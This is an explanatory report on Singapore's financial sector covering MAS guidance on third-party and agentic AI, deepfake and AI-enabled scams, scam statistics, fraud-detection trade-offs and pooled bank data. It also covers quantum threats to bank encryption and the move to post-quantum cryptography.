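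Financial institutions remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if a third party developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* summarises the more detailed draft guidelines, under which firms should test the system with their own data, test it further where the supplier discloses too little, plan for losing the system, and seek contracts with audit rights and notice when a supplier introduces AI. A large AI company may refuse to let a single bank audit it. Extra testing is more realistic protection, and would also show if an update had made the tool worse.

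The draft also listed concentration risk. If most banks tested their security with the same model, they would tend to miss the same flaws, and an attacker with a different model might find those flaws at all of them. This is another reason for banks to test with a second model.

A group of 24 organisations, including DBS, HSBC, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, produced the toolkit that MAS released in March. Its handbook has four sections covering oversight, risk management, the AI life cycle, and the skills and infrastructure a firm needs, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). The group aligned the sections with the draft guidelines, so firms should check the handbook against the final text.

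The other is a paper on AI agents, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, which MAS published with financial and technology companies on 3 July. It proposes a framework for how an agent's actions are authorised, when a person steps in, and what the system records at each decision. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes how the companies have tried it in payments, wealth management and work with clients. Those examples don't include security testing, but the framework would suit it with some adjustment. A testing agent may take thousands of steps in a night, and a person who had to approve every one would soon stop reading them. It would be better to let the agent work uninterrupted inside the sealed copy, record everything, and require approval before it touches a live system.

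## Defending customers against AI-enabled scams

Most scammers persuade customers to give away their passwords or send the money themselves, so they don't need the ways into a bank's systems that red teams look for. Because scams are outside the task force's remit, MAS, the police and the banks are responsible for defending customers against them.

The AI tools that Chia warned about in July let scammers tailor messages to thousands of people, when before they had to choose between sending everyone the same clumsy text and working hard on a few targets. A language model can write each person a fluent, individual phishing message designed to trick them into revealing login or card details. Other tools can copy a voice from a short recording or put a familiar face on a video call. Some scammers go after people who have already lost money. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Fake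 Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers* (2026) describes Facebook advertisements in which AI-generated officers promoted fake services for recovering scam losses.

### A video call with a fake prime minister

In May 2026 a scammer posing as Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, sent a man a WhatsApp message inviting him to a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. An email asked him for urgent funding related to the Straits of Hormuz and included a forged letter promising that the government would repay him within 15 business days. He signed a non-disclosure agreement, joined a Zoom call, and then sent at least S$4.9 million in several transfers to a company account the scammers had given him. He grew suspicious and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government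 Officials* (2026), issued that evening, reported no recovery of the money.

The police later obtained a recording of the call, which seemed to include the president, the prime minister, MAS staff and foreign officials. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the speakers' lips did not match their words, and all the speech came through one account. The police concluded that the scammers had laid fake speech over recorded video. At the end of the call, a deepfake of the prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance.

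An unexpected question might have exposed this fraud, but that test will become less reliable as more scammers use tools that can answer live. It is safer to end the call and ring the person's office on a number found independently. The non-disclosure agreement helped the scammers by discouraging the victim from checking with anyone.

An earlier victim fared better by reporting the scam quickly. In March 2025 a finance director joined a similar call with a deepfake of the company's chief executive, then transferred over US$499,000 from its HSBC account. When the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million the next day, he became suspicious and told HSBC, which alerted the police. Most of the money had already reached Hong Kong, but authorities there and in Singapore froze the full sum within a day, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over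 $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

### What the police figures can show

Scam cases and losses fell in 2025 for the first time since 2021 and continued to fall in early 2026, according to the police's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

| Period | Cases | Losses | Change in cases | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51,501 | S$1,112.4 million | | |
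| 2025 | 37,308 | S$913.1 million | −27.6% | −17.9% |
| January to June 2025 | 19,644 | S$500.2 million | | |
| January to June 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6 million | −14.4% | −17.9% |

The fall in cases is better evidence of progress than the fall in losses, because a few victims can change the total lost. Four cases made up S$237.9 million of the 2024 losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). The absence of a few such large cases could explain the entire S$199.3 million fall in losses in 2025, but not the fall of 14,000 in the number of cases. The improvement in early 2026 looks broader, since the median loss also fell, by about a fifth to S$1,350.

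The police may still revise the 2026 losses upwards. They have raised their figure for the first half of 2025 from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million. The revision for the first half of 2024 was much larger, from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million, as The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025) reported. A revision in the same proportion as 2025's would raise the 2026 figure to about S$450 million, still clearly below the 2025 losses, but one in the same proportion as 2024's would raise it to about S$556 million, above them.

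The cause of the fall is unclear because Singapore took several measures within about a year. It limited the number of SIM cards a person can hold, restricted the accounts of money mules (people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts), introduced caning for scammers, and ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. The totals don't show how much any one of these measures, or the banks' own controls, contributed.

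Phishing losses, which stronger login checks should reduce, fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, losses from business email compromise, in which scammers pose as a supplier or an executive to divert a company's payment, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. Login checks can't stop an employee from paying a false invoice. The figures are consistent with the banks' controls working against stolen passwords but doing little against persuasion, though a few large cases could have inflated the losses from business email compromise.

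None of this shows whether AI-enabled scams rose or fell. The police classify cases by the scammer's story and method of contact, and victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI model wrote the message that fooled them.

### What each defence stops

Banks used to rely heavily on one-time passwords, which are codes sent by text message. A customer who types the code into a fake website gives it to the scammer, who can use it on the real site within seconds. With in-app approval, the bank sends the request to an app on the customer's registered phone, so there is no code to steal. But a scammer can still persuade the customer to approve the request. The police describe parcel scams in which victims authorised a transaction thinking they were paying a small redelivery fee. An approval screen that shows the amount and the recipient in large type would help customers who read it.

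Passkeys stop a fake website from stealing a login. The customer's device creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with the bank. At login, the device uses the private key to prove who the customer is, but only to the genuine web address. A security key is a small separate device that does the same job. It is harder for malicious software on a phone to attack, but the customer has to buy it and could lose it. MAS is still studying both with the banks. Singpass, the national digital identity system, began offering passkeys on 1 July 2026, starting with iPhone users. It still accepts text-message codes, so a scammer may be able to steer a victim to that weaker method.

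Cooling periods help when a scammer has got into an account or frightened the customer into hurrying. Major retail banks make customers wait after raising a transfer limit or changing their contact details. Since October 2025 they have also blocked or held payments that would drain large sums from accounts with high balances. The finance director realised his mistake the day after paying, so a one-day hold would have kept the money in the company's account. Delays help much less against investment scams, because the victim may trust the scammer for months. They also inconvenience honest customers, such as someone who has to pay a deposit on a flat that afternoon.

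Money Lock lets customers set aside savings that nobody, including the customers themselves, can transfer online. They generally have to go to a branch or a cash machine to release the money. Chia put the protected total at about S$47 billion in May 2026, almost double the figure a year earlier. By 30 June, about 589,000 customers had locked close to S$49 billion, or roughly S$83,000 each. The lock is very good protection against someone who has taken over an account. But the total doesn't measure how much loss was prevented, and much of the money may belong to cautious people who were unlikely victims anyway.

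To guard against cloned voices, major retail banks now send customers an app notification when calling them. If someone claiming to be from the bank calls without one, the customer has good reason to hang up. In June, MAS and ABS also ended the use of nicknames on PayNow, the instant payment service, because scammers could use them to pose as real people or organisations. Neither measure depends on customers being able to spot a fake, so better deepfakes shouldn't weaken them.

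### When the customer wants to pay

In 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, victims made the transfers themselves. Login checks do little to stop these scams because the person logging in is the customer. For example, the man who sent S$4.9 million could have approved every transfer with a security key.

The bank can still notice that a payment looks wrong and step in, but some victims don't believe the warning. Since July 2025 the police have been able to order banks to restrict these victims' accounts. They had issued only 18 such orders by 30 June 2026, so this is a last resort. Scammers also avoid bank transfers altogether by having victims hand over gold bars, as they did in at least 131 cases in 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). The gold dealer may then be the last person who can intervene, and the police now work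 with dealers to train their staff.

### The problem of false alerts

Banks use fraud-detection models to flag suspicious payments, but scams are so rare among ordinary transfers that even a good model raises mostly false alerts. The October guidelines on AI risk also cover these models.

Suppose customers make 1,000,000 transfers, of which 100 are scams. A model catches 80% of the scams and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest transfers. The bank gets 80 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so about one alert in 64 points to a scam. The table compares this model with two improved versions, assuming staff spend ten minutes on each alert.

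| Scams caught | Honest transfers flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 80 | About 5,000 | About 850 hours |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90 | About 5,000 | About 850 hours |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | About 1,000 | About 180 hours |

Catching 90% of scams stops ten more but leaves staff with as much checking as before. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% spares about 4,000 honest payments from interruption and saves staff about 670 hours, which they could spend on long conversations with victims who don't want to hear that they are sending money to a criminal.

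A bank can reduce false alerts by flagging only the most suspicious payments, but it will then miss more scams. To reduce false alerts without missing more scams, it needs a better model or better information.

### Pooling data from five banks

The trial by MAS, GovTech, the police and five banks tests whether data from other banks provides that better information. For example, two customers at each of four banks might each send S$3,000 to the same account at a fifth bank, and its owner might send the S$24,000 abroad ten minutes later. Each of the four banks would see two customers paying somebody new, which is normal. The fifth would see money arrive and leave quickly, but wouldn't know that several of the payers had just raised their transfer limits. Only someone with all five banks' records would see the whole scam.

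The trial uses past transactions. Hashing, a one-way calculation, turns each account number into a code that only the bank that supplied the number can match to an account. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *MAS collaborates with banking industry to harness artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that only authorised staff have access to the data, under continuous monitoring, and that all the data will be deleted when the trial ends.

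Hashing hides an account number but not the pattern of payments. Someone who knows a customer's salary date, rent and monthly clinic bill might recognise that customer from the transactions alone. A permanent utility would increase the privacy risk considerably. It would constantly need fresh data, nearly all of it about honest people, and would give thieves another valuable target. A mistaken flag visible to every bank might also leave an innocent person unable to open an account anywhere.

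The case for such a utility depends partly on the trial's findings, due in 2027. A fair test would run the pooled model and each bank's own model on the same later transactions, allow them the same number of false alerts, and compare how much money each would have saved. The pooled model should outperform the best single-bank model as well as the average one. Before building anything permanent, MAS would also need to know whether the model can assess a live payment in the seconds before it goes through.

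The utility should also have to outperform a less intrusive scheme. In a separate trial, the police gave selected banks the numbers and holders' details of accounts they had linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. The Ministry of Home Affairs has proposed a law to support wider sharing of such information. If these lists achieve most of the benefit, pooling everyone's payment data would be hard to justify.

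### The November announcements

Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong, who chairs MAS, set out three national AI missions for finance at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 18 November. One is to detect and disrupt financial crime. Chiang (2026), in *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*, reported that MAS will start a design study in early 2027. The study will produce a blueprint for connecting information across the financial system, including who would govern the arrangement and how it would run.

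The trial's findings are also due in 2027, so MAS may start designing the system before it knows whether pooling works. Starting early would save time if the trial succeeds, and the privacy rules will take a while to settle. But by the time the findings arrive, so many people may have worked on the blueprint that MAS finds it awkward to drop.

MAS and the new Future of Finance Institute will also give developers synthetic data, initially for work on financial crime, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026). Synthetic data is made up of invented records that imitate real ones, so a company can build a detection tool without seeing customers' actual payments. But it tends to contain only the kinds of scam its makers already knew about. A tool that does well on synthetic data still needs testing on real payments, because scammers keep changing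 their methods.

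## When quantum computers could break bank encryption

A passkey protects a login because nobody can work out the customer's private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could work it out, along with most of the keys that banks use to set up secure connections and prove who sent a message. No such computer exists yet, but replacing the keys takes years, so banks have to estimate how soon one could be built.

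### What is at risk

Banks use two kinds of cryptography. Symmetric encryption encrypts and decrypts data with the same secret key. The usual standard, AES, protects most stored data and most of the traffic on a connection. Both sides need the key before they can exchange encrypted data, which is a problem if they have had no earlier contact.

Public-key cryptography uses linked pairs of public and private keys, as passkeys do. Two strangers can use such keys to agree on a secret AES key over an open network. The owner of a private key can also make a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Most systems use RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers into primes, or elliptic curves, which depend on a different hard problem.

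When a customer opens a banking app, the phone checks a signature to confirm it has reached the real bank, and the two then agree on an AES key. Banks also sign the payment instructions they send each other, and software makers sign their updates so that banks' computers will reject tampered versions. An attacker who could calculate private keys from public ones could read the traffic between the phone and the bank, forge payment instructions or sign tampered updates.

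### How Shor's algorithm works

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do exactly that. An RSA public key contains a number that is the product of two secret primes. In RSA-2048, the common version, the number has 617 digits. The method is easier to follow with 15:

1. Pick a number, say 7, and list its powers, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 15. The list runs 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeats, so its period is 4.
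2. Raise 7 to half the period, which gives 49, and take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50.
3. Multiply them to get 2,400, which is a multiple of 15. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must share a factor with it.
4. Find the shared factors with a schoolbook method. They are 3 and 5.

If a starting number doesn't work, you pick another. Even with 617 digits, an ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period, because the list may be far too long for any computer to write out before it repeats.

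A quantum computer's qubits can hold a combination of many values at once, so it can calculate the remainders for a vast range of powers in one pass. Reading the result at that point would give only one remainder at random, so the algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere, as waves do, until mostly those that fit the period are left. This method works only on problems with a hidden pattern of this kind, so it is misleading to describe it as trying every key at once, as people sometimes do.

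A version of Shor's algorithm can also break elliptic-curve cryptography. The owner of a key adds a starting point on the curve to itself a secret number of times to reach a second point, which is the public key. The algorithm recovers the secret number. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) set out the attacks on RSA-2048 and on P-256, a widely used curve, in a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The mathematics is settled, but it is not yet known whether anyone can build a quantum computer capable of running these attacks.

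AES has no known pattern that Shor's algorithm could use. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, searches for the key in roughly the square root of the usual number of tries. For a 128-bit key, that is 2^64 steps, nearly all of which have to run one after another. At a million steps a second, they would take almost 600,000 years. A 256-bit key raises the number to 2^128. According to Finextra's *Singapore warns banks to prepare for quantum computing cyber threat*, MAS also distinguished between the two kinds of encryption in its 2024 advisory, saying that quantum computers would break common public-key methods, while symmetric ones might need larger keys. But strong AES doesn't help if the two sides agreed on the AES key using RSA or elliptic curves, since an attacker can attack that exchange instead.

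### Stored data and forged signatures

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Siak (2026) writes in *The quantum threat has a deadline. What should businesses protect first?* that criminals may already be doing this, and treats how long data must stay confidential as a critical measure of the risk. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting data to unlock once breakthroughs in AI mature, according to Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026). A bank can't easily check whether its traffic has been copied, because copying it on a public network need not leave any trace on the bank's systems. Changing its encryption afterwards doesn't protect the copies.

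The first machines would probably be slow, so their owners would have to choose targets. Modern connections use a new key for each session, so a machine that took an hour to break one elliptic-curve key could open fewer than 9,000 sessions a year. Its owner would be more likely to target a link between two data centres than customers checking their balances. Older connections that use one RSA key to protect every session would be even better targets, because breaking that key would open years of recorded sessions. Banks can switch off this older method without waiting for new cryptography.

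Digital signatures are different because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. A machine built in 2035 could not be used to forge a payment in 2026. But signing keys often stay in use for years, and an attacker who breaks one can forge any number of signatures. With a software maker's key, for example, the attacker could sign a malicious update for all its customers. Replacing keys can also be slow when the key that verifies signatures is built into a device, such as a card terminal.

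Stored data is therefore the more urgent problem, though forged signatures might do more damage. Google Cloud has set a 2027 deadline for protecting stored data and expects its wider changes to continue through 2028 (Mascellino, 2026, *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*).

### How large a machine it would take

Qubits are easily disturbed. Most estimates for superconducting machines assume about one error per thousand operations, and Shor's algorithm needs billions of operations. Engineers therefore spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across many physical ones and repeatedly check them for errors. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a deliberately simple example in which 4,096 logical qubits, each made of 729 physical ones, need about three million physical qubits.

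For years, people quoted an estimate that 20 million physical qubits could break an RSA-2048 key in eight hours (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*). In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, cut the estimate to under a million qubits that would run for less than a week, without assuming better hardware (Gidney, 2025, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*).

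Part of the reduction came from a change in the arithmetic. Three French researchers showed in 2024 that the machine could work with remainders after division by many small primes, which take up far less room. Researchers had generally assumed that it needed at least as many logical qubits as the RSA number has bits. The French version needed about two trillion of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney reduced that more than a hundredfold, and the number of logical qubits fell from 6,189 in the 2019 design to 1,399. He reduced the number of physical qubits further by storing idle logical qubits more compactly and giving less room to preparing the special quantum states that the resource-intensive operations use up.

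The newest estimate for the same hardware comes from Singapore Management University. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) describe a design that still needs almost a million qubits but would finish in 2.66 days. That is about 14% faster than Gidney's design, which takes 3.10 days when they calculate it in the same way. With three times as many qubits, their design could finish in 16 hours. They developed the work with AI agents.

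Other recent papers reach much lower estimates by assuming different kinds of machines. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a machine that uses single atoms held in place by lasers. The atoms can move next to one another, which allows more efficient error correction. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes superconducting circuits designed so that bit flips, one of the two main types of error, almost never happen.

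| Estimate | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Time to break one RSA-2048 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | The same grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
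| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | The same grid as Gidney | 997,192 | 2.66 days |

On unchanged assumptions, the number of qubits required has barely moved since May 2025. The third column falls from a million qubits to 23,000 in 17 months because the lower figures depend on unproven hardware. The cat-qubit design requires each qubit to go about 100 years between bit flips, which Pappalardo and colleagues concede is far beyond anything measured. If qubits went only an hour between flips, the design would need about 45,000 of them. An atomic machine with the 10,000 qubits in the atomic paper's title would also be slow. Sharma and Lau calculate that the faster of two compact atomic designs would take about 25 years to break one RSA-2048 key.

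Both teams also have a commercial interest. Pappalardo's works mainly at Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits, and Cain's at Oratomic, which is developing atomic machines. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper from Google, objects to designs with few qubits on technical grounds. It warns that a device like Pinnacle, a superconducting design that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits but far more complicated wiring between them, might be harder to make well than a larger, simpler one. Google builds the simpler kind, so it has an interest too, but the objection is a good one.

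Quantum computers may be able to break elliptic-curve keys before RSA-2048. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter for the same protection against ordinary computers, which makes them easier for a quantum computer to break. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that 30,000 cat qubits could break a key on Bitcoin's 256-bit curve in about an hour. Cain and colleagues estimate that breaking a P-256 key would take about ten days with 26,000 atomic qubits. Banks that plan around the RSA estimates could be too late to replace the elliptic-curve keys in their newer systems.

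### What machines can do now

Quantinuum, an American and British company, has the best published result for a single error-corrected qubit. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, used 73 physical qubits on the company's Helios machine to make one logical qubit that failed about five times per million rounds of error checking. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, called this a record. The failure rate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be twice or half as high.

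How much errors fall with each larger group of physical qubits matters more than the error rate itself, because a bigger drop means that a machine needs fewer physical qubits for each logical one. Errors fell about twelvefold each time the team moved to a larger group. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives the equivalent improvement on Google's Willow chip as 2.14-fold.

Existing quantum computers are still far too small and error-prone to break bank encryption. One run of Sharma and Lau's million-qubit design would last about seven hours and check 1,450 logical qubits for errors a million times a second, giving some 36 trillion chances for a logical qubit to fail. At Helios's error rate, about 180 million of them would result in failure. If each further step kept cutting errors twelvefold, eight more steps would make a successful run likely, but each logical qubit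 would then need nearly 800 physical qubits. Helios has 98 physical qubits in all, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold that far.

Speed is also a problem. Gidney assumed that each round of error checking takes a millionth of a second. Cain and colleagues assumed a thousandth of a second for machines that use atoms, and recent experiments needed several thousandths. A calculation that takes 2.66 days at Gidney's speed would take seven years if each round took a thousandth of a second, unless a different design did more of the work in parallel.

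Companies also announce larger numbers of logical qubits, but these often use codes that detect errors without correcting them. Infleqtion ran 30 such qubits on 80 atoms, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. QuEra's 48 had the same limitation. When such a machine detects an error, the operators discard the run and start again. This works for a short calculation, but in a run of Shor's algorithm some qubit would almost certainly fail long before the end, so they would discard nearly every attempt.

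Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran two algorithms with up to 12 error-corrected logical qubits, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The researchers said they had not shown that the whole computation was protected against errors. Breaking RSA-2048 encryption would take more than a hundred times as many logical qubits, running for far longer.

### Testing MAS's timeline

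In July, Chia cited a range of five to ten years, which means 2031 to 2036. He didn't name the experts who gave that range, or those who thought it could be less than five years.

The timeline depends partly on how fast the machines can grow. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. Chips of its kind would have to double their qubit count about every nine months to reach a million in ten years, or every four and a half months to get there in five. Atomic machines have run protected computations on up to about 500 atoms and would need 102,000 for the 97-day attack, which means doubling every 16 months for ten years or every eight months for five. Researchers have already trapped more than 6,000 atoms at once, though without computing on them. The ten-year rates look demanding but plausible, while the five-year rates would require a clear acceleration along with better error rates.

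Experts have become more worried. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani surveyed 32 specialists for the Global Risk Institute in 2024. On average, the specialists gave a 19% to 34% chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years, depending on how one interprets their answers. Chia's range looks early by that measure, but the survey came out before Gidney's 2025 estimate. *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about quantum computing, warned in April 2026 that hardware experts now expected such a machine by around 2029. His reputation gives the warning weight, but it is one person's account of what others think, and many hardware experts work for companies that raise money by promising short timelines.

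The most radical sceptics doubt that a large quantum computer can work at all. The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for about two decades that noise will prevent error correction from working. In the results from Google and Quantinuum, errors fell as the groups of qubits grew, as the theory of error correction predicts. This is evidence against Kalai's view but doesn't refute it for machines ten thousand times larger.

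A bank's risk committee can safely ignore most claims of quantum advantage, which means doing something beyond ordinary computers. On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago said that a 70-qubit run had met the criteria for it. Other researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities for the first circuit of this type on ordinary machines, according to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026). The task was also unrelated to breaking encryption.

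Five to ten years is a reasonable range for planning, with some chance of an earlier date and a good chance of a later one. The main reason not to relax is that the number of qubits needed to break encryption can fall while the machines improve. Better arithmetic and more compact error correction cut the 2019 estimate of the physical qubits needed by 95% without any improvement in hardware, and researchers are now using AI tools to look for further reductions.

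Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller test for quantum computers, a 512-bit problem that ordinary computers can already solve but that uses every component of the full attack. The test would need about 6,700 cat qubits. Passing it would give banks a clear public warning, but a machine that could break RSA-2048 would be only about 3.4 times larger, so a bank that waited for the warning might have very little time left.

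### Mosca's rule

A rule usually credited to Mosca shows why the exact date matters less than it seems. Some of the data is at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the encryption add up to more than the years until a quantum computer can break that encryption.

Suppose a bank must keep customer records secret for seven years and needs four years to migrate to quantum-safe encryption, a total of 11 years. If a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in ten years, the bank should have started migrating one year ago. If it arrives in five, the bank should have started six years ago. For digital signatures, only the four years of migration count, because there is no old secret to protect.

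| What the bank protects | Total years | Machine in 10 years | Machine in 5 years | Machine in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 0 + 4 = 4 | 6 years to spare | 1 year to spare | 1 year late |
| Customer records | 7 + 4 = 11 | 1 year late | 6 years late | 8 years late |
| An insurer's medical records | 30 + 4 = 34 | 24 years late | 29 years late | 31 years late |

If a quantum computer that can break the bank's encryption arrives in ten years, the customer records at risk are those the bank sends during the fourth and last year of its migration, because they will still need to be secret then. If it arrives in five years, everything the bank sends during all four years is at risk. So is everything it sent in the past two years, which no migration plan can protect.

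The rule also shows the limits of MAS's goal of quantum resilience before the end of the decade. A bank that finished upgrading at the end of 2029 would protect its signatures under most forecasts. But if it had just sent data under the old encryption that must stay secret for seven years, that data would need protection until the end of 2036, after the latest date in Chia's range. A bank can reduce this risk by first upgrading the connections that carry long-lived data. If it did so within a year, the total for customer records would fall from 11 years to eight.

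The rule doesn't account for probability, and it treats all data as if somebody had copied it. A bank shouldn't spend as much on protecting a branch's staff rota as on protecting medical records just because both fail the rule's test. The rule is most useful for deciding what to move first.

### Weaknesses that need no quantum computer

Mosca's rule applies to any method of breaking the encryption, and AI has recently found some that run on ordinary computers. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other involves factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026).

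These findings are about old keys. American standards ruled out 1024-bit RSA for new signatures more than a decade ago, and the announcement does not mean that RSA-2048 is broken. But old keys remain in forgotten equipment, and a bank that finds one should replace it now, whatever it believes about quantum computers.

A vaguer and potentially more serious warning followed on 2 December, when three US agencies, including the NSA, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies described this as a threat alongside quantum computing but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from it. The NSA still told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, issued its own statement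 the next day. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

Lynn (2026) points out in *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?* that neither the agencies nor the companies said what the discoveries were or which systems they affect. Nothing public links the discoveries to DeepMind's work on 1024-bit keys. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed the call to move faster, which suggests that people who know the details take them seriously. A bank that based its schedule on qubit counts may therefore have less time than it thought, but it cannot yet work out how much less.

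## Moving a bank to quantum-safe cryptography

MAS wants financial institutions to reach quantum resilience before the end of the decade, a schedule based on the calendar instead of on qubit counts. That leaves about three years if the decade ends in 2029 and four if it ends in 2030. Most of the work is finding where a bank uses RSA and elliptic curves and replacing them with post-quantum cryptography (PQC). PQC runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer.

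### What MAS and CSA expect

The three tasks Chia outlined in July 2026 repeat much of the advice in MAS's 2024 circular, but MAS now plans to set dates for them. According to *MAS Targets Quantum Resilience for FIs by End of Decade* (Ivezic, 2026), the circular recommended that firms list their cryptography, decide what to move first, make algorithms easier to swap and talk to their suppliers.

In its summary of the consultation paper, MAS mentions milestones and completion timelines but doesn't list them. The proposed dates are in the paper itself, and MAS may change them after the consultation. No trade body appears to have published a response yet.

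MAS calls the milestones "indicative" and plans to set them in a circular, so a bank that misses one would not be breaking a rule. Ivezic argues that supervisory expectations are mandatory in practice. Ivezic's consultancy helps firms with this migration and so gains if they believe this, but a bank that ignored the dates would certainly have to explain why at its next inspection. The inventory may also become binding through MAS's proposed rules on IT asset inventories, which would be in a notice and which ASIFMA took to cover cryptography.

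CSA has been more specific. According to CSA's *Quantum-Safe Migration Handbook and Quantum Readiness Index* (2026), the handbook contains the "latest requirements for CII owners". Ivezic (2026) lists three dates in *Singapore Tells Its Critical Infrastructure to Finish Quantum-Safe Migration by 2031*, and Siak gives two more for other organisations that face quantum risks.

| Date | CII owners | Other organisations |
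|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | Submit a migration plan to CSA | |
| End of 2027 | | Have a migration plan |
| 1 January 2028 | New systems should support quantum-safe algorithms or be "quantum-safe ready" | |
| 31 December 2031 | Finish migrating and stop using vulnerable cryptography | |
| 2035 | | Finish migrating |

The legal status of these dates is unclear. The handbook is not mandatory, according to its disclaimer, and it uses the word "should" for the 2028 and 2031 items. CSA can bind CII owners through a code of practice or a written direction, but by early August Ivezic had found no published instrument containing the dates. The first date is the hardest to ignore because CSA will know on 1 April who has sent a plan. That date still stood on 30 November, when *PQC Compliance* (2026), a notice from the training company Quantum Academy, advertised a course on it.

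A bank could therefore meet CSA's 2031 date and still miss MAS's aim by a year or more. For a small payments firm that owns no CII, the gap between the two dates could be five years. Chia applied the aim to financial institutions in general, not just "key" ones, so the final circular needs to state whether small firms get more time.

### The replacement algorithms

In August 2024 NIST published three PQC standards, and CSA recommends all of them. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA make digital signatures.

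ML-KEM depends on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. A miniature version shows how a phone and a bank could use it:

1. The phone picks two secret numbers, 7 and 12. It does its sums on a clock with 100 hours, so 117 counts as 17.
2. It publishes sums that are slightly wrong. Three times the first number plus eight times the second makes 17, but the phone publishes 18. Six times the first plus nine times the second makes 50, and the phone publishes 51.
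3. The bank adds the two sums together. Nine times the first number plus 17 times the second is roughly 69. To send a 0, the bank would leave the total alone. To send a 1, it adds half the clock, 50, and gets 19. It sends the phone 9, 17 and 19.
4. The phone knows the secret numbers, so it can work out the exact total, 67. Going from 67 round to 19 takes 52 hours, which is close to 50, so the bank sent a 1.

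If the published sums were exact, anyone could find the two secret numbers with school algebra. Even with the errors, an attacker could find them in this small example by trying every possibility. But the middle size of ML-KEM has 768 secret numbers and a clock of 3,329 hours, and the sender adds further errors. Nobody has published a practical way to solve this larger problem, with or without a quantum computer.

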